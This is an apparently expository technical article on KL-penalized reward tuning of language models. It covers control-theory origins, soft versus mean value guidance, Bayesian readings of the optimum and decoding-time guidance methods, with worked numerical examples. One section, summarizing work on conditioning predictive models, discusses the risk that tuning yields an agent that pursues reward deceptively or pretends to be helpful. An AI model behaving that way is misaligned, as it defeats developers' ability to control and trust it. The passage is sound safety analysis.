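Control theorists found this simplification before anyone applied it to language models. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves randomly between states and a controller that can rescale the probability of each move. The controller's total cost is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, plus a cost for each state the system visits. The uncontrolled system corresponds to the base model. Todorov minimized cost instead of maximizing reward, but his optimal rule has the same form, with each uncontrolled probability multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost-to-go of the next state. This exponential obeys a linear equation, which is the backward recursion for ψ when the number of steps is fixed.

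He also interpreted the KL cost as money the controller pays the system to change its usual behaviour. Before each move, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. If the price is negative, the controller receives money instead. At the first token of the example, the optimal price is log(0.561/0.30) = 0.626 for B and −0.467 for A. The average payment is 0.147, which is the KL divergence of π* from the base model at that token.

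Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* treats the continuous version, in which a controller steers a system disturbed by noise. The equation for the lowest achievable cost is nonlinear and hard to solve. Kappen writes this cost as −λ log ψ, where λ plays the role of β, and the equation for ψ is linear. Its solution is an average of exp(−cost/λ) over paths the system could take without steering. Kappen credits the logarithmic substitution to Schrödinger and its first use in control theory to Fleming. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* stresses the practical benefit of simulating uncontrolled paths forward in time instead of computing backwards from the end. Sampling continuations from the base model to estimate ψ uses the same idea.

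Kappen's method requires steering to be penalised less in directions with more noise. Language models meet a similar condition automatically, because the KL penalty is higher for favouring unlikely tokens than plausible ones.

One of Kappen's examples also shows when an optimal controller should do very little. A particle has to pass through one of two slits while noise deflects it. When the slits are far off, the controller should steer towards their midpoint, because the noise will probably carry the particle to one or the other. It should steer towards one slit only when little time is left. Similarly, if every possible next token has the same twist, π* keeps the base model's probabilities and changes them only at a later token where the choice affects the reward.

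Piray and Daw proposed that the brain plans in a similar way, by storing a map of where its default behaviour leads. The map stays useful when goals change, because only the rewards at the end are different. Similarly, we can reuse continuations sampled from a base model, scoring them again to compute the twist for a new reward function or a new β.

### When the policy does not choose the next token

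The rule assumes that the policy can change the probability of everything that follows a prefix. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) lists this as a key assumption of KL control, which requires that the controller can freely set the distribution of the next state. An ordinary language model meets the assumption because its transitions are deterministic, meaning that the next prefix is always the old prefix plus the chosen token. The model samples each token at random, but the policy sets the token probabilities.

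When a language model runs searches, executes code or exchanges messages with users, some of the text in the transcript comes from outside the model. Suppose that B is a call to an outside tool, which returns C with probability 0.4 and D with probability 0.6. The policy determines the probability of calling the tool, but it can't change the probabilities of the tool's results. It therefore incurs no KL penalty after B, and the correct value of B is the plain average, 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40.

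The optimal policy is then very different. The weights for the first token are 0.7 × exp(0.6/0.2) = 14.06 for A and 0.3 × exp(0.4/0.2) = 2.22 for B, so the probability of B falls from 0.30 to 0.136. If we used the soft value of 0.819 by mistake, the policy would call the tool 56.1 percent of the time:

| Policy when a tool decides between C and D | Probability of B | J |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value of B (0.40) | 0.136 | 0.558 |
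| Base model | 0.300 | 0.540 |
| Mistaken value of B (0.819) | 0.561 | 0.458 |

Using the wrong value gives a worse result than not tuning the model. No policy can produce the tilted distribution over whole transcripts, which has a J of 0.693, because C would have to follow B 99 percent of the time.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls this error optimism. A possible outcome with a very high value dominates the average of exponentials, even when bad outcomes are more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the calculation implicitly assumes the agent can influence chance events. Both correct the error by optimizing only over policies that leave the probabilities of those events unchanged.

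Zhou and colleagues give the general form of the soft Bellman equation, which treats the policy's choices differently from outside randomness such as a tool's reply. We take β times the log of the average exponential over the policy's choices, as before, but the ordinary average of the soft values over outside outcomes. Averaging V is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the twist ψ, so the twist before the tool's reply is 148.41^0.4 × 1^0.6 = 7.39 instead of 59.97. The recursion for ψ is no longer linear, and averaging exp(r/β) over complete sampled transcripts no longer gives the correct ψ.

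A tool that always returns the same output for the same input, such as a calculator, causes no such problem, because the two kinds of average are equal when there is only one possible reply. The error is small when the soft values of the possible replies differ by much less than β.

### A case that we can compute exactly

The backward recursion is infeasible for a real language model because there are too many prefixes. It becomes practical if many prefixes share the same twist. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) analyses a base model that is a Markov chain, meaning that its next-token probabilities depend only on the current state, such as the last few tokens. The paper also assumes that the reward is a sum of terms r(i, j), one for each move from a state i to the next state j. Prefixes of equal length that end in the same state then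 have the same possible futures, so we need only one calculation for all of them.

For this case it is convenient to count only the rewards still to come. Let P be the matrix of base-model probabilities for moves between states, and define a second matrix

G(i, j) = P(i, j) × exp(r(i, j)/β)

Let h be the vector of twists, with one entry per state. Every entry is 1 at the end of the response, and each multiplication by G gives the twists one step earlier. The optimal probability of moving from i to j is G(i, j) × h(j) / h(i), where h(j) comes from one step later than h(i). For 100 states and 1,000 tokens, the calculation takes about 10 million multiplications, although there are 100 to the power of 1,000 possible sequences.

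The running example fits this form if we assign the reward of 0.6 to the move from the start to A and the reward of 1 to the move from B to C. The entries of G are then 14.06 for start to A, 0.3 for start to B, 59.37 for B to C and 0.6 for B to D. A, C and D are endings, so their entries in h stay at 1. The first multiplication gives B a value of 59.37 + 0.6 = 59.97. The second gives the start a value of 14.06 × 1 + 0.3 × 59.97 = 32.05, which equals Z. A now has a value of 1 instead of 20.09 because its reward is counted in the move to A. The next-token probabilities are the same as before.

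Longer sequences show how the optimal probabilities depend on the number of tokens left. Suppose there are two tokens, G and H. The base model follows G with another G half the time, but follows H with G only 10 percent of the time. Each move to G earns 0.2, and β is 0.2. After a G, the optimal policy chooses G again with these probabilities:

| Position of the token | Probability of G after G |
|---|---|
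| Last | 0.731 |
| Second to last | 0.812 |
| Third to last | 0.844 |
| Far from the end | 0.869 |

At the last token, only the immediate reward counts. Earlier, choosing the token G is worth more because it also makes further Gs more likely. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the probabilities converge far from the end whenever the base chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. There, h is proportional to the leading eigenvector of the matrix G, a vector that the matrix only rescales. The same optimal probabilities then apply at every such step, so one eigenvector calculation replaces the long series of multiplications.

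Both assumptions are restrictive for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that conditions on only the previous two tokens already has 2.5 billion states, and modern language models condition on thousands of tokens or more. Some rewards do split into local terms, such as the repetition penalties that Balasundaram and Rameshwar mention, but scores from reward models and mathematics checkers usually don't. For such rewards and a model that conditions on a long context, almost every prefix has its own twist, which we have to estimate from a sample of continuations.

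## Reading the optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The twist of a prefix is an average of exponentials, which is hard to interpret directly. We can treat it as a probability by imagining a reviewer who reads each finished response and accepts it with a probability that increases with its reward. The tilted distribution is then the distribution of the base model's accepted responses.

### The accepted responses

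Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities using evidence. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

Here each possible response is a hypothesis, the base model is the prior, and the evidence is that the reviewer accepted the response. Suppose the reviewer accepts y with probability c × exp(r(y)/β), where c is a constant small enough that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. Bayes' theorem gives

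P(y | accepted) = π_ref(y) × c × exp(r(y)/β) / (c × Z)

The denominator is the overall probability of acceptance. The constant c cancels, which leaves π*.

The earlier method of keeping or discarding whole responses, called rejection sampling, carries out this procedure literally. In the example, the largest possible c is exp(−1/0.2) = exp(−5) = 0.0067. If the base model generates 10,000 responses, we expect these numbers:

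| Response | Generated | Acceptance probability | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 0.135 | 947 | 0.439 |
| BC | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.556 |
| BD | 1,800 | 0.007 | 12 | 0.006 |

The last column is π*. If we halved every acceptance probability, the reviewer would accept about 474, 600 and 6 responses, and the shares would stay the same. We therefore don't need to know c to define the posterior. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses the same construction for any target distribution known up to a constant, and stresses that the rejection step is hypothetical.

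Researchers call this approach control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* gives every step an imagined event, "this step was optimal", whose probability is the exponential of that step's reward. A language model that gets a single reward at the end needs only one such event. The tutorial also assumes a prior in which all actions are equally likely, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Adding β × log π_ref(y) to the reward recovers the language-model objective.

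### The twist as a forecast

For an unfinished response, the probability of eventual acceptance is the average acceptance probability over the base model's continuations:

P(accepted | s) = c × ψ(s)

So the twist is the probability of acceptance given the prefix, up to the same constant. In the example, the probability is 0.216 before the first token, 0.135 after A and 0.404 after B. The next-token rule is Bayes' theorem applied to a single token:

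π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × P(accepted | sa) / P(accepted | s)

For B this is 0.3 × 0.404 / 0.216 = 0.561, as before.

The twist's averaging property is also easier to understand in this form. A forecast of acceptance must equal the average of the forecasts we would make after seeing one more token, since otherwise we could improve it without new information.

If c has its largest possible value, the soft value is

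V(s) = r_max + β × log P(accepted | s)

After B, this gives 1 + 0.2 × log 0.404 = 0.819. If a prefix is certain to lead to acceptance, its soft value equals the highest reward.

### Reward training as variational inference

Statisticians call the overall probability of the observed event the evidence. For any policy π, we can write its logarithm as

log P(accepted) = log Σ π(y) × [π_ref(y) × P(accepted | y) / π(y)]

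The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

log P(accepted) ≥ E[log P(accepted | y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since log P(accepted | y) is r(y)/β + log c, the ELBO equals J(π)/β + log c. The policy that maximizes J therefore also maximizes the ELBO.

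In the example, the log evidence is log 0.216 = −1.533. The base model's ELBO is 0.540/0.2 − 5 = −2.300, which is 0.767 lower. This gap is KL(π ‖ π*) when π is the base model, and it shrinks to zero as π approaches π*.

Variational inference is a standard method for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the highest ELBO, and therefore the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Reward training with a KL penalty does the same search over the policies that the network's weights can express. Korbak and colleagues prove the equivalence for β = 1 and rewards that are never positive. The second condition rules out little, because subtracting the highest reward from every reward leaves π* unchanged.

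Statisticians also approximate posteriors by sampling, without training anything. For language models, the simplest version is to filter out unacceptable responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version to agents whose weights the developer can't access. It treats the fixed agent as the prior and uses a separately trained value function and sequential Monte Carlo to draw approximate samples from the posterior over whole transcripts. The paper reports better results than prompting on simulated shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. It also reports better results than reinforcement learning with GRPO when the method is given enough computation at generation time.

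The earlier problem of replies from outside the model also applies to agents, because accepting only some transcripts changes how often each reply appears. Hwang and colleagues include the environment's replies in the prior. They can do this because they run many copies of a simulated environment and discard the unlucky ones. An agent that places a real order once can't do the same.

Levine corrects for optimism by holding the environment's probabilities fixed, and he shows that this is a case of structured variational inference, which restricts the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior. In the earlier tool example, the best policy in this restricted family still has a KL divergence of 0.678 from the posterior.

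### Minimizing the opposite divergence

A different group of methods minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), with the target first. Korbak and colleagues give the example of Generative Distributional Control, a 2021 method that trains with distributional policy gradients. This divergence is the sum over responses y of π*(y) × log [π*(y)/π(y)]. Only the part containing log π(y) depends on the policy, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average log-probability that the policy gives to responses drawn from π*. Ordinary supervised training does the same with a dataset in place of π*.

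Since we can't easily draw responses from π*, a distributional policy gradient draws them from the current policy and weights each one by π*(y)/π(y). If the policy is still the base model, the weights in the example are 4.63 for BC, 0.63 for A and 0.03 for BD. Training then raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its weight. The unknown Z scales all the weights for a prompt equally.

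Both divergences are zero only at π*, so the choice between them doesn't matter if training can reach π*. Away from π*, they can rank policies differently. By KL(π ‖ π*), always answering BC (0.588) is better than the base model (0.767). By KL(π* ‖ π), the base model (0.627) is better, because always answering BC gives zero probability to A and so has infinite divergence.

The difference is clearest when a policy can't represent the target. Suppose training can change the first token's probabilities but not what follows B, so that B leads to D 60 percent of the time. The best policy then depends on the direction:

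| Divergence minimized | A | BC | BD | KL(π ‖ π*) | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π*) | 0.864 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 0.678 | 0.978 |
| KL(π* ‖ π) | 0.439 | 0.225 | 0.337 | 1.175 | 0.481 |
| Target π* | 0.439 | 0.556 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that minimizes KL(π ‖ π*) avoids B, because choosing it would produce too many BD responses, so it almost never gives the best answer, BC. Minimizing KL(π* ‖ π) instead keeps B as common as it is under π*, so BC stays reasonably likely, but a third of the responses are BD and get no reward. In general, reward training, which minimizes the first divergence, tends to miss good responses, while minimizing the second tends to include bad ones.

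In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe the same contrast between pretraining and reward training. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that people write, so the model may also produce text that nobody would write. If we treat human approval as a measure of how likely a person would be to write something, reward training penalizes the model for producing such text but not for leaving out things people would write. They suggest that these omissions could even help safety when the aim is to predict what a person would write.

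### Is this still reinforcement learning?

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models. They point to the collapse when training maximizes reward alone. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the blog version of their paper, gives the example of a model that gets a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Infinitely many sentences would qualify, and repeating the word adds no reward, but the model ends up producing text that has little variety and mentions Paris as often as possible.

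Their main argument is that reward maximization without a KL penalty leads to collapse, whereas Generative Distributional Control works well even though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that KL-penalized training succeeds because it matches a target distribution. We can still write J as an expected reward, but that reward then contains the term −β log π(y), so it changes whenever the policy changes. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, goes further and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching.

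Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target from the choice of algorithm. This separation also lets a developer check the target before training. The developer could approximate the posterior with a slow sampling method and read some of the responses. If they are bad even though the approximation is good, the problem lies in the reward, β or the base model, and a better training algorithm won't fix it.

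The comparison supports the claim that a target distribution is useful, but not that the base model is the right starting point for it. In the comments on the blog version, one reader argues that a model should usually give its best answer, and that if variety is valuable, the reward should include it. This reader calls closeness to the original text distribution "more of a hack", useful mainly for exploration and for keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. Another replies that human feedback may never be reliable enough to optimize without such a constraint, and that staying close to existing data is a principled choice if the aim is to predict the world well. The two disagree partly about whether the tuned model should make decisions or represent a distribution over texts.

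Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view doesn't yet explain why expected reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, as Bai and colleagues observed in 2022. The formulas for how the optimum changes with β may partly explain this. If the variance V of the reward stays constant as β falls, the optimum gains V/β in expected reward and has a divergence of V/(2β²), so the gain is √(2V × KL). In the example, this gives a gain of 0.075 at β = 1 (the true gain is 0.073) and 0.32 at β = 0.2 (the true gain is 0.28). But a policy in the middle of training need not be optimal for any β, so the observed relationship may have another cause.

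### Tuned models as conditioned predictors

Hubinger and colleagues use the equivalence to ask what kind of system reward training produces. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the text that its data collection would record. A prompt conditions the predictor on having observed a particular text. A reward can specify a less direct condition, such as observing some text that meets a given standard. The KL penalty sets the strength of the update. A large β gives a modest update, and having no penalty corresponds to certainty that the condition holds.

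They call the idea that tuned models work this way the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, and consider it "plausible, but uncertain". The hypothesis matters for safety because, if it is true, a developer could control a tuned model by choosing what to condition on. If training instead produces an agent that pursues high reward, possibly deceptively, choosing the condition does not guarantee control.

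They describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a predictor of human text needs some machinery for modelling people who pursue goals, and training could repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Second, a complicated condition may take more information to encode in the weights than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. They expect a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining data into the tuning, to help with the first problem.

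The mathematical result can't settle the question, because it determines the optimal probabilities of responses to each prompt but not how a network computes them or what it does on prompts unlike those in training. Even if tuning conditions a predictor, the condition may be unclear. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

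Trained models also differ from the posterior in practice. They often collapse onto one successful style of response and ignore others that would earn as much reward, although tilting keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as in the base model. Hubinger and colleagues think this suggests there may be other, more serious differences. They suggest that stopping training early can replace an explicit penalty, but don't think the formal equivalence still holds in that case. The equivalence also doesn't apply directly to the recent models that, according to Lambert, developers train without a KL penalty.

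### When the acceptance event is real

Most reward training has no reviewer who accepts responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so one can object that the reward is not a likelihood and that calling π* a posterior only renames it. Whether this objection holds depends on the reward.

With a hard constraint, acceptance is a real event, because it means that the response satisfies the constraint. A classifier can also supply a real likelihood. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that a response is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r/β) equals that probability, so if the classifier's estimates are accurate, π* is the base model's distribution given that the response is inoffensive. If the base model produces two responses equally often and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their posterior odds are 3 to 1.

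Changing β changes the event being conditioned on. At β = 0.2, the likelihood is the fifth power of the classifier's probability, which is the probability that five independent reviewers would all find the response inoffensive. The odds become 243 to 1. With only one classifier, this counts the same evidence five times. A developer might still want such a strict policy, but the evidence alone doesn't justify it.

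A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones corresponds to a checker that accepts every correct answer and accepts an incorrect one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 0.7 percent at β = 0.2. These acceptance probabilities would be a real likelihood if the checker had that error rate, but developers don't usually choose β by measuring how often a checker makes mistakes.

Reward models trained on comparisons are further from a real likelihood. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. At β = 1, tilting therefore multiplies the base model's odds between two responses by the rater's odds. But the model describes only comparisons, so a single response has no acceptance probability. The closest real event is winning a comparison against a response with a much higher reward. If the gap is 5, the probability of winning is 0.00669,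 close to exp(−5) = 0.00674.

For some rewards, even the imagined reviewer is impossible. In the earlier example, the reward is 1 per token and length has no cap. At β = 10, Z is finite and π* exists, but for any positive c, a long enough response would have an acceptance probability above 1. Levine points out that we can drop the event and keep exp(r/β) as a plain weight without changing the calculations. The formulas for π*, the twist and the next-token probabilities don't depend on the event.

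We can test a real likelihood by checking whether people find about 90 percent of the responses with a score of 0.9 inoffensive. The likelihood also determines β, which must be 1 if the reward is a log-probability. When the posterior is only a way of rewriting π*, Bayes' theorem gives no reason to prefer one β to another, and π* is justified only if J describes what the developer wants. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for the probability that a response has some yes-or-no property and using its logarithm as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the update can move the model from the base distribution.

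## Choosing between average reward and average exponentiated reward

Several methods guide a language model with the mean value instead of the soft value. The mean value M(s) is the plain average reward of the base model's continuations of s, and these methods choose the next token with

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(M(sa)/β)

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to sum to 1 over the possible next tokens.

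In the example, M is 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B. The optimal policy used the same values in the earlier tool example, so mean guidance also lowers the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.136. Without the tool, the optimal policy raises it to 0.561. The two guides differ only at this first token. The token after B ends the response, so its mean value and soft value both equal the reward, and both guides give C a probability of 0.990.

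| Guide for the first token (second token optimal) | Value of B | Probability of B | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.400 | 0.136 | 0.615 |
| None | – | 0.300 | 0.666 |
| Soft value | 0.819 | 0.561 | 0.693 |

In this example, not guiding the first token would be better than guiding it by mean value. B has a low mean value because the base model usually follows it with D, but the guided policy almost never does.

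### Controlled Decoding

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) is an early method of this kind. It trains a separate network, called a prefix scorer, to predict M, and adds the network's output divided by β to the base model's logits. It builds on FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021), a method for generating text that satisfies a constraint. For a hard constraint, the correct multiplier for each token is the twist, which is the probability that the finished response will satisfy the constraint. Mean guidance fails here because the mean value is minus infinity for every prefix that could still lead to an unacceptable response.

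Controlled Decoding has its own objective, which applies separately at each prefix s:

E[M(sa)] − M(s) − β × KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))

The average is over next tokens a drawn from π. Mudgal and colleagues prove that mean guidance is the only policy that maximizes this objective. The result is the Gibbs variational principle applied to a single token. The objective applies a KL penalty only to the next token, and its reward term is calculated as if the base model writes everything after that. This is why mean guidance was optimal in the tool example, where the policy couldn't influence the reply.

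The paper calls this objective "more restrictive" than the one for whole responses. It adds that its experiments measure KL over whole responses, which favours training algorithms such as PPO and DPO that optimize that quantity directly.

In practice the guide acts at every token. With exact mean values, mean guidance never has a lower J than the base model. Along a response, the changes in mean value sum to the final reward minus the base model's average reward, and the KL terms sum on average to the KL divergence of the whole response. The expected sum of the per-token objectives is therefore J(π) − J(π_ref). At each prefix, keeping the base model's probabilities would contribute zero, so the maximizing choice contributes at least zero. In the example, mean guidance gains 0.018 at the first token and 0.419 after B, which it reaches 13.6 percent of the time, so the second gain adds 0.057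 on average. Adding both to the base model's 0.540 gives 0.615.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Token-by-token guidance earned more reward for a given KL than PPO or DPO when the reward was based on response length, but it offered little improvement when the reward measured helpfulness and harmlessness. A variant that samples several blocks of tokens from the base model and keeps the block with the highest mean value did much better. With six blocks at a time, it roughly matched choosing the longest of 50 complete responses. This variant uses mean values only to rank blocks, so the size of the differences between the values doesn't matter.

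### Value Augmented Sampling

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses the same guide but makes a stronger claim. Its Proposition 3.1 states that mean guidance maximizes expected reward subject to a limit on the policy's KL divergence. The example shows that this is false for whole responses.

The advantage of a token, M(sa) − M(s), is the amount by which it changes the mean value. Their proof correctly starts from the fact that a policy's expected reward exceeds the base model's by the sum of its tokens' advantages, averaged over the policy's own responses. It then optimizes each token's distribution separately, which ignores that an early token determines which later advantages are available.

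At the first token of the example, A has an advantage of 0.06 and B has −0.14. After B, C has an advantage of 0.6 and D has −0.4. The optimal policy gains 0.590 on average at that point, minus a KL penalty of 0.171, for a net gain of 0.419. Choosing B is therefore worth −0.14 + 0.419 = 0.279 in total, compared with 0.06 for A. The proof includes only the −0.14 for B, and it imposes the KL limit at each prefix separately instead of on the whole response.

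The method still worked well in practice. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat those of a PPO-trained model about 60 percent of the time. They were about as good as the best of 128 sampled responses and took less than a sixth of the computation. To save time, the method computes values only for the base model's most likely next tokens and assigns the average of those values to all other tokens. This makes it usable with commercial models that provide only a few token probabilities. Han and colleagues used it to guide GPT-3.5 in searching for homes through a programming interface. With one worked example in the prompt, guidance raised the success rate from 62.8 to 84.5 percent. These results show that mean guidance is useful, but none of the experiments compares it with guidance by the soft value.

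### Averaging over a better model's continuations

In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that Controlled Decoding averages over the continuations of an untuned model. Their ideal guide is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from a prefix, without a KL penalty for the later tokens. For B this value is 1, which raises B's probability to 0.760 and gives a J of 0.676. While mean guidance undervalues B, this guide overvalues B because it ignores the KL penalty for making C likely.

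Since that ideal is unknown, they sample continuations from a model that developers have already tuned and average the rewards. They use this average to guide the tuned model's next-token probabilities rather than the base model's, which tilts the distribution a second time. Suppose the tuned model in the example is already π*. With the guide's coefficient α set to 1, as in their experiments, the probability of B rises from 0.561 to 0.654. J falls only slightly here, to 0.690.

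The second tilt could move the policy much further from the base model over many tokens. For rewards between 0 and r_max, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base model is at most (1/β + T/α) × r_max, where T is response length in tokens. For π*, the limit is r_max/β at any length. They report average rewards up to 1.45 times those of Controlled Decoding, but that method's code was unavailable, so they compared against an approximate version without its trained module.

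### Using both values

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines two guides. The first comes from a small model tuned with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The method multiplies the large model's probability for each possible next token by the ratio of the small model's probability after tuning to its probability before tuning. If the small model were perfectly tuned, the logarithm of this ratio would be (V(sa) − V(s))/β, so this step approximates soft-value guidance. The second guide is a network trained to predict the mean value, and it ranks chunks of several tokens.

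They also tested each guide in both roles. These are the scores for gpt2-medium, a model with 345 million parameters, guided by models about a third of its size:

| Use of the guide | Guide | Positive film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.80 | −2.67 |
| Choosing tokens | Ratio from the tuned model | 4.48 | −2.63 |
| Choosing tokens | Mean value | 2.73 | −2.63 |
| Ranking chunks | Ratio from the tuned model | 4.57 | −0.97 |
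| Ranking chunks | Mean value | 4.90 | 0.63 |

The ratio was much better at choosing tokens for film reviews, while the mean value was better at ranking chunks in both tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on individual words and that summaries need more context, but acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the results. The two guides were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show which value is the better guide.

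### The counterexample in Q♯

The correct guide was already known by 2025. Zhou and colleagues prove in *Q♯* that soft-value guidance gives the optimal policy when the chosen token fully determines the next prefix, but they credit the result to earlier work, including a 2018 paper on planning by Piché and colleagues. Their own contributions include a method for learning the guide and a direct criticism of Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling.

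The criticism is based on a small decision tree. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the mean value is 0.05. As β approaches zero, mean guidance always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy always goes right and chooses the continuation that earns 1. The optimal policy starts to favour the right branch once β is below about 0.73.

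Zhou and colleagues add that mean guidance can also move further from the base model than the optimal policy does. If the base model goes left with probability p_L and right with probability p_R, the KL divergence at the first choice approaches log(1/p_L) for mean guidance and log(1/p_R) for the optimal policy. But this leaves out the second choice, where the optimal policy raises the probability of a continuation from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent, which adds log 20, or about 3, to its divergence. Over the whole response, mean guidance therefore has the larger divergence only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R. If the two branches are equally likely, the divergence is 0.69 for mean guidance and 3.69 for the optimal policy. The optimal policy still has the higher J for every β, but it doesn't always have both a higher reward and a lower KL.

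The tree is a counterexample to Han and colleagues' claim about the whole-response problem, but not to the theorem in Controlled Decoding, which concerns the next-token objective.

### When the two guides agree

Only differences between the values of the next tokens matter, so the two guides give the same next-token probabilities at a prefix s exactly when V(sa) − M(sa) is the same for every next token a.

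To see what the gap depends on, write the reward of a continuation as M + d, where d averages to zero. Then

V = M + β log E[exp(d/β)]

If d is small compared with β, exp(d/β) is approximately 1 + d/β + d²/(2β²). Its average is 1 + Var/(2β²), where Var is the variance of the reward among the base model's continuations. Since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x,

V ≈ M + Var/(2β)

The soft value therefore gives a bonus to prefixes with varied outcomes, because the optimal policy can favour the better outcomes. In the example, the variance is 0.24 after B and zero after A. At β = 1 the approximation gives B a value of 0.52, close to the exact 0.523. At β = 0.2 it is no longer accurate, giving 1.00 instead of 0.819. At β = 0.1 it gives 1.6, which is higher than any reward in the example.

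If the rewards span a range R, Hoeffding's lemma puts M − V between zero and R²/(8β) for every β. Using M instead of V therefore changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most exp(R²/(8β²)). With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 1.13 at β = 1 and 22.8 at β = 0.2. The actual factor for A and B in the example is 8.1.

The two guides also give the same next-token probabilities at small β in some cases. This happens at the last token, because choosing it fixes the reward and leaves no variance. It also happens if the rewards after every next token follow normal distributions with the same variance, because the gap between the guides is then exactly Var/(2β) for every token and cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

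### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the mean value is the probability p that the base model will finish correctly. The twist is

ψ = (1 − p) × 1 + p × exp(1/β) = 1 + p × (exp(1/β) − 1)

This increases with p, so the mean value and the soft value always rank tokens in the same order. They rank A and B differently because A earns 0.6 with certainty. If A instead had a 60 percent chance of earning 1, its soft value would be 0.899, above B's 0.819.

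The strength of the guidance still differs. Suppose β is 0.1 and one token has twice the success probability of another. The two guides then multiply the odds in favour of the better token by these factors:

| Success probabilities | Mean value | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 10% and 20% | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 40% and 80% | 54.6 | 2.00 |

When β is small, the soft value multiplies each token's probability by something close to p, which amounts to conditioning on a correct answer. Mean guidance depends on the differences between tokens' values of p instead of their ratios. It is too weak on hard problems, where every p is small, and too strong when success is common. As β approaches zero, it always picks the token with the highest p, even if the base model rarely uses that token and others are nearly as good.

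### Results on path-finding and mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested soft-value guidance and Controlled Decoding on a path-finding task. In a star graph, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. A model given ordinary next-token training learns the shortcut of picking the first step at random and following that path to its end, which is right 20 percent of the time when there are five paths. Soft-value guidance brought accuracy close to 100 percent, and Controlled Decoding did about as well. The reinforcement-learning method REINFORCE and the preference-training method RPO did no better than the shortcut, and DPO scored zero.

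This result favours guidance over those training methods, but it doesn't show which of the two values is better. The outcome is almost certain once the model has taken its first step, so the variance is close to zero and the two values should be nearly equal.

The mathematics experiments show a clearer difference. They used two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, a guide with 1 billion parameters and a β of 0.1. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems and MATH contains competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the KL divergence from the base model in brackets:

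| Base model and test | Unguided | Mean value | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

Soft-value guidance was only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than mean guidance, but mean guidance had two to three times the KL divergence. When Zhou and colleagues lowered β on GSM8K, the divergence of mean guidance rose steeply and its accuracy eventually fell below the base model's, while soft-value guidance stayed stable. This is consistent with the calculation for 0/1 rewards, where a small β makes mean guidance favor tokens with high success probabilities far too strongly.

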